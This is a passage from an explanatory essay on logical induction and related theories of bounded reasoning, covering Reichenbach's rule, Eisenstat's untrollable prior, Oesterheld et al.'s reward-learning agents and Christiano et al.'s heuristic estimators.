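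I think that largely concedes Rob's point about speed.

The bound gives a guarantee when the list is in a good order, but it doesn't show how to find that order. Rob accepted that a faster version of LIA with a well-chosen list might perform well, but he expected any success to come from the list, with the criterion serving at most as a sanity check.

### The cost of running LIA

Even with a good list, LIA would be extremely slow. For the sentences a trader has bet on, Budgeter has to consider every labelling that fits the published proofs, and 100 unrelated sentences have about 10^30 labellings. MarketMaker also has to search through lists of prices. The participant who argued against uniform guarantees doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like LIA, partly because suitable prices are so hard to find when the orders are known only to be continuous.

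The blogger nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, sees a more general problem. LIA searches over polynomial-time strategies, but the search takes longer than polynomial time. Any program that someone can run in practice is one of the strategies being searched over, not the search. Useful techniques such as averaging several models can already be part of an individual strategy, so the theory describes only the extra benefit of a search that is too slow to run in practice. On this view, the mistake bound's guarantee of results that compare well with those of every practical strategy is available only to someone who can run that search.

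The bound also applies to exponential-time traders in the thinned market of *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, if LIA supplies the prices. Each of these traders has a polynomial-time copy on LIA's list, and the copy's bound applies to the original.

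## What the objection means for models of reasoners

Game theorists and economists usually model people as knowing every logical consequence of what they know. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that logical inductors "can already serve as a drop-in replacement" for such reasoners in those fields and in theoretical models of artificial agents. Whether they are right depends on whether a theorist wants to show that some kind of long-run learning is possible, specify what a reasoner should believe today, or supply beliefs to an agent that has to act on a given day.

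### Long-run learning

The theory works best for questions about the long run. Many economic models assume "rational expectations," meaning that people's forecasts contain no errors they could have predicted. A theorem called unbiasedness from feedback shows that a reasoner with limited computing power can learn to forecast mathematics this well, for sentences that a program can write down quickly and that the axioms settle. If there is time to compute whether earlier sentences are true before the market prices the next one, the average gap between price and truth shrinks to zero.

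Without such feedback, even a good reasoner's record can look terrible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular, very remote digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner that cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But if the block of a billion sentences comes out true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block comes out false, that share drops below 10%. Logical inductors learn to price these sentences near 50 cents, provided the digits are unpredictable.

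The theory is less useful for showing what a reasoner will fail to learn. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction gives no upper bounds on a bounded reasoner's abilities and no effective estimates of the computation a task needs. An economist who wanted to prove that investors cannot see through a complicated security would need such a bound. The criterion can't provide one, because it doesn't limit how long the reasoner can compute each day.

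### A belief for today

Garrabrant and colleagues write that they would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9. This suspicion concerns a single belief, and their theorem about such digits does not support it.

The theorem concerns sequences of sentences that are pseudorandom with a given frequency. For a frequency of 10%, a tenth of the sentences must be true in the long run, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that a polynomial-time strategy can select using the market's prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents. If it fell below 9 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, collect $1 on about a tenth of its shares, and gain at least a cent per share on average.

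The sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7" is too easy for this purpose, because a trader can calculate the nth digit by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. The positions for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, but the position for n = 4 is far too large to write out.

Even if these digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor could price the sentence for n = 5 at 95 cents on day 5, and do the same for every n up to a million. Putting a sentence into other sequences doesn't help. "prg(32) = 17," for example, belongs to both the sequence "prg(n) = 17" and the sequence "prg(32) = n." Garrabrant and colleagues use such sequences to show that its price eventually becomes reasonable. They say this will "hopefully" happen before the reasoner can run the program on 32, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

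In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer accept that their own theory has the same limitation. Their ideal agent must converge to even odds on remote binary digits of π, but need not offer them at the start. They add, without proof, that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to give a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

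Defenders of logical induction reply that the criterion is a standard for how beliefs develop over time and was never meant to test one day's beliefs. Probability theory, by contrast, can rule out a set of beliefs at a single moment, for instance because the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't add up to 1. The reply is a fair defence of the criterion, but it counts against the replacement claim, since a model of a single decision needs beliefs at a single moment.

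### Beliefs for an agent that must act

An agent with a deadline also needs to think about the right question. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that LIA cannot do this, so someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture has no way to make it concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute the conjecture. They suggest that another algorithm could direct the computation and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are related, but call this idea speculative.

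Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited time. To choose between actions a and b, an agent has to ask what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program that will choose a, then "the agent chooses b" can be disproved, and the probability a logical inductor gives it goes to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the inductor will have reasonable beliefs about what follows from such a sentence. They compare this with Fermat's last theorem, where a mathematician in 1993 could say something sensible about what the theorem's failure would imply, but after it was proved, its failure implied everything, including 1 = 2.

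According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent that simply maximizes expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities fails for related reasons. The agent could avoid the problem by sometimes choosing at random, but they do not think rationality should require randomness.

### Reichenbach's problem

Philosophers encountered the gap between long-run success and present belief well before logical induction. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach defended a simple rule for estimating long-run frequencies: if 30 of the first 100 observed cases have some property, estimate that 30% of all cases will. Nobody can prove that the frequency will settle down, but if it does, the rule will eventually come as close to the right value as anyone likes, so a person loses nothing by following it.

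Critics answered that infinitely many other rules have the same advantage. One rule estimates 90% for the first million cases, whatever they show, and uses the observed frequency after that. It converges whenever Reichenbach's rule does, but the two can make very different predictions for tomorrow. Reichenbach knew about such rivals and preferred his own rule for its simplicity, but convergence doesn't justify that preference. Logical inductors raise the same problem, because a logical inductor remains one even if someone overwrites its first million days of prices.

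Formal learning theorists, including Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte, replied that a learner can aim for more than convergence, such as changing its mind as few times as possible. Suppose the question is whether all ravens are black. A learner that answers "yes" until it sees a raven of another colour changes its answer at most once. A learner that answers "no" after seeing only black ravens has to switch to "yes" at some point, in case they are all black, and may then have to switch back. A learner that aims to minimise changes of mind therefore has a reason to answer "yes" as long as every raven it has seen is black.

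This works less well for mathematics. A learner asked whether a sentence will ever appear on the list of proved sentences changes its answer at most once if it says "no" until the sentence appears. A learner that guesses "yes" early may have to switch to "no" and then back to "yes" when a proof arrives. Avoiding changes of mind therefore favours the learner that waits for proofs, which is the behaviour that provability induction rules out.

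### A prior that resists misleading proofs

Some other accounts of limited reasoning impose requirements at finite stages. One began with a problem that Abram Demski described in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*: someone can push a Bayesian's beliefs about mathematics almost anywhere by stating only truths.

Suppose the Bayesian gives A a probability of 50%, and thinks B is only 40% likely if A is true. A "troll" then proves that A implies B. This eliminates the cases in which A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls to about 29%. Ten such proofs in a row reduce it to about 1 in 10,000, and similar proofs about the negation of A can raise it again. The troll can always find such proofs, because no computable prior can assign a probability above one half to every theorem and below one half to every refutable sentence.

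*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids this. It starts with a fixed probability distribution that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn. The reasoner models true sentences as being drawn from this distribution one at a time, with any sentence skipped if it contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and," "or" and "not." When a sentence is proved, the reasoner updates on that sentence having been drawn next.

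An undecided sentence could always be the next one drawn. If the lottery gives S and its negation each a chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability of S stays between 0.1% and 99.9% until the announcements settle it, whatever the order of the proofs. The probabilities converge and become fully coherent only in the limit. Their final values depend on which sentences nature announces but not on the order, and they obey all the laws of probability if nature eventually announces every theorem.

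The finite bound is loose because the chances in the lottery add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 sentences can have a chance above 1 in 1,000. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can therefore still swing across any given range.

The prior also rules out an important kind of learning. It treats every announcement as a draw from the same distribution, so a reasoner using it never learns that some kinds of sentence are more likely to come next. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a version based on programs that print infinite lists of sentences, which would allow an infinite pattern to have a positive probability.

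### Agents that learn from rewards

The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues estimate rewards instead of the probabilities of arbitrary sentences. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

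- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing its advice, and the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, a different one each round, and the other always gives 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always right, so the agent can estimate its reward at less than 0.6 only finitely often. Its average reward must then be at least 0.6 in the long run. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent can achieve this only by taking the second option almost every time.

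Both conditions still allow a million bad rounds at the start, but the agent that Oesterheld and colleagues construct has guarantees at finite stages. It auctions off each decision, and every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the winner's advice and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

Each hypothesis also gets an allowance. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) in each round n after round i. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, which is less than 24 after a million rounds.

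That alone guarantees little, since an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates. But the construction also implies a lower bound on rewards, which Oesterheld and colleagues do not state. Let hypothesis 3 be the one that promises the sure 0.6. It never loses money, so after about 780 rounds its allowance is enough to bid 0.6 every time, and the winning bid is at least 0.6 from then on. Over a million rounds, the agent therefore earns at least 599,500, or 0.5995 per round.

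This guarantee can specify a number of rounds because the reward arrives at once, whereas a trader in a logical inductor's market may wait almost forever for a proof. The number still depends on the hypothesis's position in the list. If the same hypothesis were number 10, it might need about 10^27 rounds. With allowances that shrink like 1/√n instead of 1/n, it would need only about 1,100 rounds, but the agent could then overestimate by up to 0.0033 per round over the first million rounds.

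The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, but it lacks the coherence of a logical inductor. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could restore it. The agent also considers only the current round's reward, not the effect of its choice on later rounds.

For game theory, even the long-run predictions are weak. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone with a fixed move, some pair of these agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Two agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, but the criterion does not determine which of the many possible patterns they will reach.

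### Estimates from a finite set of arguments

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) drops the endless sequence of days. Its goal is a "heuristic estimator," a program that takes a mathematical question and a finite set of arguments and returns a best guess. The estimator's main principle is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

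One of their examples is the question of whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, output 256 zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each of the 2^256 inputs has a 1 in 2^256 chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The theorems about logical inductors do not give this kind of answer to a single question.

Such guesses can change completely. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, so if we treat the primality of x and x + 1 as independent, both should be prime about once in (ln N)² cases. Then someone notices that one of them must be even, and the estimate drops to zero.

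Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have for any finite set of arguments. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should respect proofs, and it should ignore the order and repetition of arguments. These properties constrain a single day's beliefs and don't refer to a limit. But Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all six, so the properties are not yet guarantees. For example, treating every step of a small logic circuit as independent gives a 47% chance that the circuit outputs 1, when the true figure is 25%. Their own more sophisticated estimator often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

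They also give up the demand that every valid argument improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so a correct proof has made the guess worse. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can usually succeed.

Christiano and colleagues also don't promise that the estimates converge to the truth. A logical inductor would eventually learn to trust heuristic arguments after seeing them predict well, but Christiano and colleagues want to know what makes such an argument good before that record exists. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continues this work by looking for a general theory of such estimates, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator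 not be able to predict its own errors.
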